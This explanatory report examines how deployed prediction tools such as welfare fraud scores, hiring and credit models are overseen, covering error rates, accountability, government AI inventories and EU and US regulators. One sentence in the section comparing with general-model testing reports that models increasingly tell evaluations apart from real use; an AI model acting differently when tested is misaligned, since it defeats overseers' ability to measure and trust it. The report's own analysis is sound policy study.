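# Who oversees deployed AI and prediction tools, and where accountability fails

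## Prediction tools and the work of overseeing them

A prediction tool is software that estimates an unknown or future fact about a person or case and so influences a decision. Welfare agencies use them to flag possibly fraudulent claims, employers to rank job applicants, lenders to set interest rates, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, and police forces and courts to judge who may offend again. Many are machine-learning models, which find patterns in past cases and apply them to new ones, while others are little more than weighted checklists. Overseeing these tools means finding out where they are used, how often they are wrong and for whom, and getting someone to correct the errors. Regulators, auditors, courts, parliamentary committees and journalists do some of this work, as do the organisations that build and run the tools.

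### From a score to a decision

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and picked eight tools to study closely. HireVue, a hiring platform, predicts job performance, and employers use the result to decide whom to interview or hire. Upstart predicts whether a borrower will repay, which determines whether they get a loan and at what rate. COMPAS estimates the chance that a defendant will be re-arrested within two years or miss a court date, and judges use it when they decide on release and bail. ImpactPro selects patients for a programme for people at high medical risk by predicting their healthcare costs. Costs are a poor measure of need, because people with bad access to care have smaller bills than their health would warrant. Somebody chose to use costs as the measure, and that choice affected who got help as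 much as anything in the mathematics did.

Wang and colleagues cover only machine-learning predictions of an individual's future outcome, so they exclude PredPol, which directs police patrols to areas. The wider sense of "prediction tool" includes PredPol and tools that estimate a present fact, such as whether a claim is fraudulent. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018), a study centered on the police risk tool HART, likewise groups future events with present conditions, because both usually produce a yes-or-no answer.

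People who claim Universal Credit, a UK state benefit, can ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for an advance before their first payment arrives. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, describes a tool that uses live claim data to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent. A member of staff reviews the evidence for each high-risk request and approves or declines it. Such a tool needs a threshold, the score above which a case is treated differently. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also subjects more honest people to checks. Where to set it is a policy choice that can't be determined from the data, though it can easily be mistaken for a technical setting.

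DWP reports no outside supplier for this model, so it is both the provider (the organisation that builds a tool or puts it on the market) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it to make or support decisions). These are often separate organisations. HireVue is a provider, the employer who buys its service is the deployer, and the applicant, who chose neither, is the person affected. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to spot or prevent risks.

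A good prediction can still lead to a bad decision. For example, a court that sets a high bail because a defendant looks likely to reoffend may make reoffending more likely. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) therefore argues for evaluating the whole intervention, meaning the tool together with what people do in response to it, rather than the prediction alone. Some economists and computer scientists hold that certain decisions need only a forecast. Whether to carry an umbrella, for instance, depends on the chance of rain, and the umbrella does not change the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real policy problem like this. Fraud detection probably comes closest, since checking a claim does not change whether it was honest, but stopping a payment can still do harm that accuracy figures don't measure.

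### A welfare office with 100,000 claims

A hypothetical welfare office uses a tool to score 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. The tool flags 5,000 claims for investigation, including 1,000 of the fraudulent ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 94,000 | 95,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The 4,000 honest people in the top row are false positives. The tool misses half the fraud, and its precision, the share of flagged cases in which the prediction is right, is 1,000 out of 5,000, or 20%.

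The same table supports more favourable descriptions that are also accurate. The tool sorts 95% of claims correctly and leaves 96% of honest claimants unflagged. It is ten times better than chance, since 5,000 claims drawn at random would contain about 100 frauds. But a tool that flagged nobody would be right about 98% of claims. A single headline figure is therefore of little use unless the reader can recover the four cells behind it. DWP reports that its advances model is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a random control group. In the invented office, three times better than chance would mean a precision of 6%. At DWP, the precision depends on how much fraud turned up in the control group.

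Precision also depends on how common fraud is where the tool is used. Suppose a second office buys the tool, in a district where only 200 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and it still catches half the frauds and wrongly flags about 4% of honest claimants. The same software would then catch 100 frauds and wrongly flag some 4,070 people, for a precision of about 2.4%. Something similar has happened with the Public Safety Assessment, a pre-trial tool whose developers drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the original data.

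Whether 4,000 false positives are too many depends on what happens after a request is flagged. DWP reports a median delay of one day for requests that its model flags and staff then approve. An office with the same error counts that froze payments for six weeks would do more harm.

### What one claimant can see

A wrongly flagged claimant sees a request for payslips or a late payment, but the letter does not mention the score. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them. The official handling the case may not know either, because DWP does not give staff the risk rating or tell them that the model produced the referral, and it mixes in control-group cases. This is a sensible precaution against staff deferring to the score, but it also means they cannot tell the claimant why the claim was selected for review.

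Even a claimant who found out about a mistaken flag could not tell from that one case whether the tool had 95% precision or 20%. Either tool could have made the mistake, since 5% of flags are wrong at the higher precision and 80% at the lower. Complaints also won't reveal the fraud that the tool missed, because the 1,000 people who committed it have no reason to report the error.

Differences between groups are even harder to detect for claimants, who can't work them out from a decision letter. In July 2025, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model - Fairness Assessment* (2025) compared how often the model referred people from various groups with how often staff then rejected their requests. The model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but staff rejected referred requests from both groups at equivalent rates, so a larger share of honest non-UK claimants went through a review.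 The model also referred people in some age groups more often than the comparison group, and was right about them less often. The department judged the concerns minimal, kept the model running and committed to retraining it.

Totals can also hide problems. DWP counts a referral as correct when staff decline the request, so a wrongly declined request is recorded as a success for the model. Too few referred claimants had answered the optional equality questions to allow analysis by race, sex or disability, so the assessment covered only one of the nine legally protected characteristics, age. Staff can find missed fraud only by investigating claims that the tool did not flag. If staff at the invented office investigated a random sample of 1,000 unflagged claims, they would find ten or eleven frauds and could use that rate to estimate the total number missed, which is 1,000 in this example.

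### Accountability as a relation

If the people affected cannot see the errors, someone who can see the totals has to ask about them. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), the standard account from public administration, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

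For the welfare office, this means that a named official must explain to a specific body why the threshold is where it is and why wrongly flagging 4,000 people is acceptable. The body must be able to ask for the table and call the answer inadequate, and that judgement must be able to have consequences, even if another body imposes them. Ombudsmen and audit offices, for example, can often only expose problems and make recommendations, and rely on a parliament to apply pressure. Putting the table on a website would not be enough. Bovens treats openness as a precondition of accountability, because openness alone does not oblige anyone to look.

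*LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, treats standards as a separate element and holds that an accountability relation exists only when actor, forum, standards, process and consequences are all present. Including standards is useful because, without an agreed one, there is no basis for deciding whether a precision of 20% is acceptable, and the hearing becomes an exchange of opinions. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party, with courts often arbitrating over harms. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) goes further and treats being harmed as almost always enough to entitle a person to demand an explanation. That principle seems right, but in practice a wrongly flagged claimant does not know there is anything to demand, so accountability depends heavily on institutions.

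DWP's accountability to Parliament works only in part. After questions from the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, DWP disclosed by letter that the advances model had led staff to reject around 7,000 requests over three years and had directly saved less than £5 million, though it said its wider controls had prevented much larger losses. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, what proportion investigators had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. These are nearly the same figures as those in the table above. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the numbers. DWP had said ten months earlier that the advances model refers requests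 for review before payment, so both statements may be true. A month after the answer, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model to choose existing claims for review, with staff making the decisions.

### Who does the checking

DWP's fairness assessment is an internal check, done by the organisation that built the tool. A customer can also check what it has bought, and an outsider can check either the developer or the customer. All three kinds of check apply to the software that US crime laboratories use to estimate how strongly a DNA sample points to a particular person. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developer validates the software, and how each laboratory must then run its own study before using it in casework, to establish the range of samples for which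 it has shown acceptable performance. A judge may later look at whether a given result falls inside that range, and the courts in *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston* threw out results that did not.

Providers know their own code and data best, and they also want the product to look good. Only the customer is likely to notice that its district has a tenth of the fraud, but it has staked money and reputation on the purchase. Outsiders have less at stake and often see only what others let them see. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an earlier DWP analysis, from February 2024, became public because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it under freedom of information law. DWP does not disclose how widely it uses the model. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big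 Brother Watch, cites internal documents for the figure in circulation, almost a million claims scored a year. The IMA, an official watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, looked into possible discrimination by nationality and sought assurances from the department. Its report, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), recorded no further action.

### The tasks in order

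Oversight of a tool like the welfare office's breaks down into eight tasks, and each leans on the ones before it.

1. Someone has to find the tool. If nobody outside the office knows that it scores claims, nobody asks for the table.
2. Someone has to establish who answers for it, and to which authority. Otherwise the office points to the supplier, the supplier points to the office, and each regulator takes the matter for another's.
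3. The office has to check the tool before use. A trial on old claims with known outcomes would reveal the 20% precision while it was still cheap to walk away. Skip that and the first 4,000 honest people are the trial.
4. An independent auditor has to examine it against stated criteria. Without one, the only figures come from people with a reason to quote the 95%.
5. The office has to monitor the tool in use. Fraudsters change their methods and benefit rules change, and accuracy drifts away from whatever the trial showed.
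6. When something goes wrong, someone has to investigate. An office that settles each complaint as a one-off will not discover that forty of them share a cause.
7. An authority has to enforce the rules, or else every finding up to this point is advice.
8. Those wronged need redress. Enforcement may fix the tool for next year's claimants and do nothing for this year's, and by Wang and colleagues' account some 30,000 Dutch parents whom a welfare algorithm wrongly accused of fraud had no recourse.

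When an investigation finds a new kind of error, the next pre-use check should also look for it.

### How this differs from testing a general model

Much public discussion of AI safety is about tests that developers and outside experts run on general-purpose models before release. Because such a model has no single use, the testers look for anything harmful a user could do with it, such as a novice getting help towards making a biological weapon. The welfare tool's use is known from the start, so the open questions are how often it errs, about whom, and what happens to those people next. The evidence for answering them is more in the office's case files than in laboratory tests.

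In both kinds of work, testing before release is not enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap": results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world, and it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, that controlled tests cannot account for real-world conditions, so measurement has to continue after deployment. A fraud classifier will not behave differently because someone is testing it, but the claims it assesses will still change. A general model can also become a prediction tool, as when a caseworker asks a chatbot whether a claim looks suspicious. Used this way, the chatbot has no set threshold and, unless the office keeps a log, there is no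 record of whom it flagged.

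## Finding out which tools are in use

Governments mostly find their own prediction tools by asking the offices that use them. The answers go into an inventory, also called a register, which an agency may publish or keep private. This method is cheap, but it depends on each office recognising that it has such a tool, being willing to report it and having someone free to fill in the form.

### How an inventory is made

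US federal agencies have had to list their AI since an executive order of December 2020, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issues instructions each year. Agencies report "use cases", meaning applications of AI to a particular need, so a single entry can cover several models. FEDmanager's *OMB Issuing Updated Guidance on AI Use Cases* lists some of the fields: the stage of development, whether the agency built or bought the tool, and whether it involves personal information. The agency must also state the expected benefit and decide whether the use is high-impact, meaning that the output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must manage the risks of high-impact uses, which gives them some reason to avoid the label.

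Some AI uses never get their own entry in an agency's inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify common commercial products together on one form unless a use is high-impact, and it exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from this certification. Agencies can also leave entries out of the public version if they are sensitive or describe research that does not yet influence decisions about anyone. The Justice Department describes its 2025 inventory as incomplete because of such restrictions, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*.

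Each agency does most of the checking of its own entries. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, occasionally reviews them too. In one review of 23 civilian agencies, GAO recommended that 15 of them add required information to their inventories and make the data follow the guidance.

Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 3,611 uses at 56 agencies for 2025, about half of them deployed or in pilots, and calculates growth of 105% from 1,757 the year before. But several agencies had filed late in 2024, and FedScoop puts the corrected total for that year at 2,133, which lowers growth to 69%. Agencies deemed 445 of the 2025 uses high-impact, and Government Executive (2026) reports that 215 of those belong to Veterans Affairs. A high number is plausible for a department that runs hospitals,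 but agencies also differ a good deal in how readily they apply the label.

### Why simple models drop out

The welfare office's fraud score could easily be a regression, a formula that multiplies each fact about a claim by a weight and adds up the results. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), reports that in 2023 OMB required agencies to include every regression model, however simple, in the federal inventory, but dropped that requirement in 2024. A tool could therefore leave the inventory even if its code hadn't changed.

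The statutory definition also leaves room for argument. It includes systems that work "without significant human oversight" and systems that learn from data and improve. An agency can argue that a formula is neither if a statistician fitted its weights once and staff always review its flags. The argument is stronger for a points system that a committee set by discussion. Definitions like this one focus on new computing methods, so they may miss many of the older tools used to sort claimants and defendants.

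New York City's law handles this better. Under Local Law 35, an agency must report a tool if it uses machine learning, predictive analytics or a similar method, if it makes or assists decisions, and if those decisions materially affect the public (NYC Office of Technology & Innovation, *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools*, 2026). A city official told the council in 2024 that not all such tools are AI, and that not all AI meets the law's definition (citymeetings.nyc, *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools*, 2024). Deciding whether an effect on the public is material still requires judgement. An office that uses a score only to choose which files a caseworker opens first may sincerely believe that the score doesn't affect the public.

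### The tax agency's list

GAO spent almost two years on the IRS audit. It compared the agency's inventories from 2022 to 2025, tested them for blank fields, duplicates and inconsistent dates, and checked some entries against technical documents. It also read other records for signs of unlisted tools and interviewed the officials responsible for them. It did not verify the content of every entry.

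In June 2025 the IRS's internal inventory held 126 active uses, up from ten in August 2022. The agency had marked 65 as sensitive, exempt research or both, which left 61 that it could publish. Only 25 of those appeared as individual entries when the Treasury, its parent department, released its list in January 2026. Officials said some of the others were left out because the staff who ran them asked for that or because the Treasury withheld them. The agency had also retired a few tools between June and January. The public could therefore read individual entries for about a fifth of the uses in the June inventory.

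Some of the growth since 2022 came from uses that were discovered late. GAO found 43 uses that had begun before the first inventory but were not added to the internal list until 2023 or later. A tool for spotting possible insider threats, which the agency started in November 2022, was not added until June 2025.

GAO found at least one fault in 62 entries. Over a quarter of uses had no stated benefit, though the form at the time combined purpose and benefit in a single field, which OMB has since split. Nearly 10% lacked the tool's status or stage of development. These gaps matter less than a dispute over one entry. The IRS had built a model to help select tax returns for research audits, and two other units had since adopted it to choose taxpayers for audits based on risk. The agency listed all three uses under one entry because their goal was similar. GAO rightly wanted separate entries,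 because a single entry doesn't require anyone to check how the model performs in each use. A tool that performs well on one group of taxpayers can flag far more honest people in another, like the fraud score whose precision fell from 20% to 2.4% in a district with less fraud.

The agency's criminal investigators used several AI products from contractors to gather online information for building cases, but none was in the inventory. The investigators said they had left them out because OMB's 2024 instructions were unclear about commercial tools and because an entry might have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement. GAO responded that they could address the second concern by putting a brief entry in the main inventory and the details in a separate restricted one. The investigators planned to submit seven more uses. The AI that the contractor ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities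 was also missing from the inventory until GAO raised the issue. The officials in charge of that contract said they had not known that ID.me was using AI.

Staff cuts made this harder. The team that kept the inventory lost over three-quarters of its people in 2025, suspended its quality reviews and began accepting entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. That choice has some merit, since a thin entry at least gives an overseer someone to call. The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to search existing contracts.

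### An agency with nothing to declare

The Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, published no AI inventory for any year from 2021 to 2024. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* records that the agency had adopted a machine-learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programmes. Agency officials told GAO they had believed there was nothing to report from 2021 to 2023, but nobody had asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer.

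The 2024 gap has a different cause. By then the agency had drawn up an internal list of 21 uses and promised on its website to publish an inventory by December. It missed that deadline, and officials could not explain why, because the staff responsible had left and no one had documented the decisions. The agency published its first inventory, with seven uses in early development, on 12 March 2026. GAO recommended written procedures and named roles, and a 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress would require the agency to follow that recommendation.

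Without an inventory, an agency's fraud tool stayed hidden for years, and the agency had discontinued it by the time auditors looked. Outsiders would have learned no more from an empty inventory. Zou (2026) notes in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* that California reported no high-risk AI in any of its agencies last year, despite public controversies over several programmes.

### New York, state and city

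The New York State Comptroller, an elected auditor, has examined both the state's agencies and New York City's. The April 2025 audit of four state agencies found that nobody had an inventory of the AI in use. Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says* reports that the Department of Motor Vehicles had exempted its facial recognition software from AI oversight, although the state's technology office had determined that the AI policy applied.

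The state published its first inventory that December. It lists 19 programs from 13 of roughly 100 agencies, with a notice that the technology office had not independently validated them. The inventory includes a document checker and a translation tool from the Department of Motor Vehicles, but not the facial recognition software that the department has used against fraud since 2010 and that the Comptroller had singled out eight months earlier.

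Zou found other gaps by comparing the inventory with contract records and earlier publicity. Two agencies use Dataminr, a threat-monitoring service, but only one listed it. The other, the State Police, does not appear in the inventory at all. Chatbots at county welfare departments were also missing. The head of the technology office told a budget hearing that the list was probably "smaller than it should be" and guessed that agencies had withheld entries for safety or privacy. Neither the office nor the police would tell Zou whether the police had submitted anything, so an outsider cannot tell a lawful omission from a failure to report.

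New York City has been reporting for longer. Its 2025 register lists 86 tools, up from 55 the year before, and some entries are informative. For example, the city's child welfare agency describes a model that ranks open investigations by the likelihood of severe harm to a child within 24 months. The agency has about 50,000 investigations a year and can give about 3,000 of them an extra quality review, so it picks those with the highest scores. It does not show the scores to the reviewers or the investigators. The entry gives the size of the test set, about 205,000 observations, but not how often the model was right on it.

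Only 19 of the 58 participating agencies reported any tool, and the Department of Buildings was among the 39 that reported none. The Forum, a local paper, reported in its account of the Comptroller's 2023 city audit that the department lets building facade inspectors use AI to find defects and does not require them to report whether they did. At the 2024 hearing, the city official said that agencies "need to be the ones who are identifying the tools" (citymeetings.nyc, *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports*, 2024). A council member then raised the department's zero as a concern. The department's figure for 2025 is still zero. That may be correct under the law's definition, but no one outside the department appears to have checked.

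The Comptroller followed up with the city in August 2026. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had only partly carried out each of the three recommendations from 2023 and still had no agreed definition of AI. According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the Comptroller's central complaint was that the city has no complete inventory and relies on agencies to report their own tools. The city correctly responded that its latest register contained a record number of tools, but that does not show the register is complete. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which city law required by June, is supposed to analyse agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. By late August, City Hall had budgeted six posts for the office and announced little else about it.

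### Registers open to the public

Canada published its first federal register, with 409 entries from 42 of more than 200 federal bodies, in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry, counting what agencies entered in each field and coding how the descriptions presented data, uncertainty and human judgement. Almost a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses, and many that describe error-prone work, such as classifying or summarising documents, mention no limitations.

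The study classes 86% of the systems as internal, but a tool that only officials use can still affect the public, for example by determining whose parcels they open. The border agency's name-matching software, which flags high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register.

Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability". Their counts support the narrower point that a typical entry does not give a citizen enough information to challenge a decision. Their broader argument, that the register presents AI as dependable equipment and so discourages challenge, rests on their reading of the register's wording. They did not examine the systems or how officials use them.

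The counts from different registers are hard to compare, because each government lists different things.

| Register for 2025 | Bodies with entries | Entries | What goes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | 56 | 3,611 | AI uses at any stage, with exemptions |
| Canada, federal | 42 of over 200 | 409 | AI systems in development or use, mostly internal |
| New York City | 19 of 58 | 86 | Tools that assist decisions with a material public effect |
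| New York State | 13 of about 100 | 19 | AI that directly affects the public |

The UK and Dutch registers cover algorithms rather than just AI, so they can include simple scoring models. UK central departments must publish a record for any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that interacts with people directly, with exemptions for matters such as national security. The record for the Universal Credit advances model is longer than most American entries and describes the staff's role in each decision, but it does not give the model's precision. The Dutch register opened in December 2022 as a voluntary scheme for ministries, municipalities and other public bodies. The Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed central government in 2024 and counted 433 AI systems, of which only about 5% were in the register.

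### Looking for what is not listed

Contracts are a good place to start, since about 80% of the IRS's AI uses involved a contractor. Zou used contract records to establish that the State Police used Dataminr. But IRS procurement officials warned GAO that a keyword search can miss AI, because contracts tend to specify the result the agency wants rather than the technology. An official who had tried such searches still thought them feasible, and GAO suggested asking the AI governance team for better search terms. Contract searches won't find tools that an agency built itself, such as DWP's advances model.

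Freedom of information requests can reveal information about in-house tools. The Public Law Project obtained DWP's early analysis of bias in its fraud model this way. But requesters have to know enough to ask, and agencies can refuse on much the same grounds that let them withhold a register entry. These laws also generally apply only to public bodies, so requesters can't get a supplier's own files unless the agency holds a copy.

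Interviews, which GAO relied on heavily, can reveal tools that left no useful written record. They work only if the auditor reaches the right people and those people know which tools they are running. The ID.me officials did not know, and at the Small Business Administration the people who might have known were gone. An auditor with legal powers will find out more than a researcher who depends on goodwill.

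Journalists can compare sources that no agency has a reason to compare, such as old and new inventories. FedScoop noticed that the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, an image-analysis service, was in the 2023 federal inventory but not in the Justice Department's list for 2024. The omission does not show whether the FBI stopped using the software or stopped reporting it. Reporters tend to find tools that someone has already publicised or complained about, so they are probably less likely to find a formula that ranks grant applications than facial recognition or police surveillance, which attract attention.

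Each of these methods finds some tools that the others miss. An overseer who can use only two should choose a contract search and interviews in the offices that make decisions about people. Together, these would probably have caught most of the omissions at the IRS and the Small Business Administration.

### Businesses

Private companies seldom have to tell anyone which prediction tools they use. The main exception is the EU AI Act, under which providers must enter most high-risk systems in an EU database before putting them on the market. Public authorities that deploy such systems must also register their use, but private deployers generally do not have to. The database can therefore show that a CV-ranking product exists, but not which employers use it. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public.

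The US Food and Drug Administration publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised for sale, but the list does not identify the hospitals that use them. New York City's hiring law makes employers post audit results on their own websites, but there is no central list of the results. Otherwise, outsiders learn about commercial tools largely when a government buys one. New York State's inventory, for example, includes Eightfold, a hiring platform that the state's Labor Department uses to match jobseekers with vacancies. Eightfold faces a lawsuit over its screening of applicants, but the private employers that use it do not have to appear in any comparable state list.

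## Establishing which authority is responsible for a tool

Few public authorities deal only with AI. Most have power over a sector, such as banking, or a type of wrong, such as discrimination, and gained it long before anyone sold prediction tools. Several authorities may therefore be able to act on one tool and none on another, and a tool's register entry rarely helps a reader tell which authorities, if any, can act.

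### From the tool to the authority

Anyone looking for the responsible authority needs five facts.

1. The sector. Financial supervisors already inspect banks, so they can ask about a scoring tool on the same visit. A clothes retailer has no such supervisor.
2. The decision. Software that ranks job applicants carries legal duties that do not apply when a company uses it to rank sales leads.
3. The place. Some powers depend on where the affected people are, others on where the company has its main office.
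4. The provider. Many laws on hiring, lending and benefits bind whoever makes the decision and barely touch the company that sold the software.
5. The deployer. A public body answers to auditors and a parliament that have little or no power over a private firm.

The next step is to list every body that these facts make relevant and note whether it can obtain documents, test the tool, order changes or impose fines. One body seldom has all four powers. GAO, for instance, could read the IRS's technical documents but could only recommend changes. Separate lists for the provider and the deployer are useful because an authority with full powers over an employer may have none over the employer's supplier.

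### Who does what under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as inferring employees' emotions at work. High-risk systems are allowed but must meet strict requirements. Some are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products. The rest are stand-alone systems for listed uses, which include hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and border control. Chatbots and deepfakes mostly require only disclosure, and the Act places few requirements on other systems.

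Whether a tool counts as high-risk depends more on the decision it informs than on its statistical method. The high-risk list includes tools that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, cut or reclaim a benefit, so the invented welfare office's fraud score would probably qualify. A bank's tool for detecting financial fraud may use much the same statistics, but the list's entry for credit scoring excludes it. A provider can also claim an exemption for a listed use if it concludes that its system poses no significant risk, for example because the system performs a narrow procedural task. This exemption is not available for systems that profile people, as most scoring tools do. According to the law firm Cooley, the European Commission proposed that providers claiming the exemption should no longer have to register their systems, but legislators refused.

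Six kinds of body share oversight. The table shows the role each would have for a private employer's CV-ranking tool once the high-risk duties are in force.

| Body | General task | Role for the CV-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying authority | Chooses and supervises notified bodies | None |
| Notified body | Assesses certain products and biometric systems before sale | None, because the provider assesses itself |
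| Market surveillance authority | Investigates systems on the market, orders corrections, imposes fines | Main authority |
| Fundamental-rights body | Enforces laws on equality, privacy and other rights | Can obtain AI Act documents for its own cases |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | Supervises AI that EU institutions use | None |
| AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models and some systems built on them | Supervises the provider in certain cases |

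High-risk hiring, credit and welfare tools go on sale without independent approval, although the public may assume otherwise. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, distinguishes checks before sale, which fall to notifying authorities and notified bodies, from later checks by market surveillance authorities. For most stand-alone systems, only the later checks involve an outside body.

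The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists those later powers, which include access to a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, as well as corrective measures and penalties. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain without proving that the tool harmed them. That could help applicants who suspect that software rejected them but have only a standard letter as evidence.

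Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, fundamental-rights bodies must now request AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not have the documents, it must get them from the provider or deployer. This spares companies duplicate requests, but it also makes an equality body depend on an authority that its government may not have appointed. In June 2026, all 27 member states had named their rights bodies, but only nine had clearly designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, according to a tracker by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Rights bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

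Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The amendment also gives it sole charge of systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, and of systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities remain responsible for some fields, including regulated products, critical infrastructure and systems that police or border agencies provide.

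If a developer of a general-purpose model sells its own CV-ranking assistant, the AI Office would supervise the developer, while the national authority would supervise the employers who use the assistant. The AI Office would probably also supervise a ranking feature inside LinkedIn, which the Commission has designated a very large platform. A national authority that suspects such a provider of a breach can ask the AI Office to intervene, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. During that time the national authority can examine how employers use the tool, but a company it does not supervise will hold much of the evidence about how the tool works.

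### The new dates and the law that applies until then

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published the amendment, which postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said the delay was needed because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready on time.

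A less noticed rule, covering systems already on the market when the duties begin, may matter more than the delay. These systems come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Cooley points out that this test applies to a type and model, not to each copy, so a supplier that sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can sell the same design to new employers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk duties. This gives suppliers a reason not to improve old tools significantly. Suppliers often retrain prediction tools on new data, and the amendment does not settle whether a retrained model counts as a new design.

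Existing systems that public authorities are meant to use must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, whether or not their design changes. This deadline is in the article on systems already on the market, so a welfare tool first sold in 2028 would have to comply from the start. Cooley's table of dates could give the impression that every public-sector system has until 2030.

In the meantime, the original bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025. Most disclosure rules began in August 2026. New bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. None of these rules requires the provider of a CV-ranking tool to show that the tool works. The ban on emotion inference does prohibit hiring tools that infer a candidate's feelings from a video interview.

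Data-protection law fills part of the gap. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automated decisions about its drivers. *Décisions automatisées*, a notice by the French data-protection authority (CNIL), traces the case to a 2020 complaint in France on behalf of more than 170 drivers, partly about the company cutting them off from the platform. The Dutch authority led the case because the GDPR gives the lead to the authority where a company has its main EU base, and Uber's European company is in Amsterdam. The fine shows that an authority can act on prediction and management tools without the AI Act, but it came six years after the complaint.

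### The United States

No single US authority oversees all prediction tools. OMB writes the rules for the federal government's own tools, and each agency applies them to itself. An OMB memorandum of April 2025 requires agencies to appoint a chief AI officer and to stop using any high-impact tool that lacks certain minimum safeguards. The officer can waive a safeguard if they record the reasons and report the waiver to OMB. The same officer also promotes the use of AI and is under pressure to show that the agency is adopting it.

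Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit agencies but are outside that chain of command. An inspector general works within an agency but independently of its management, and can read its records and subpoena documents from contractors. GAO can compare agencies. Neither can order an agency to change a threshold or switch off a model. Only the agency's leadership, the White House, Congress or a court can do that.

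These arrangements do not extend to the states, which run unemployment insurance and food assistance. If the invented welfare office belonged to a US state, a state auditor, the legislature, the courts and whichever federal department pays for the benefit would oversee it. The federal department can attach conditions to its money, and these may influence the office more than any AI policy would.

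Different agencies oversee businesses in different areas, applying older laws. The Food and Drug Administration handles medical devices, banking supervisors and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau handle credit, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) handles discrimination at work. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive conduct in most industries, such as a supplier's false claim that its software is free of bias.

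Agencies do not always use the authority they have. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage, without any proof of intent. Scoring tools usually do harm this way, since they can put older applicants at a disadvantage without anyone instructing them to. The EEOC then closed its pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. The law did not change, so applicants can still sue, but they now have to find the evidence themselves.

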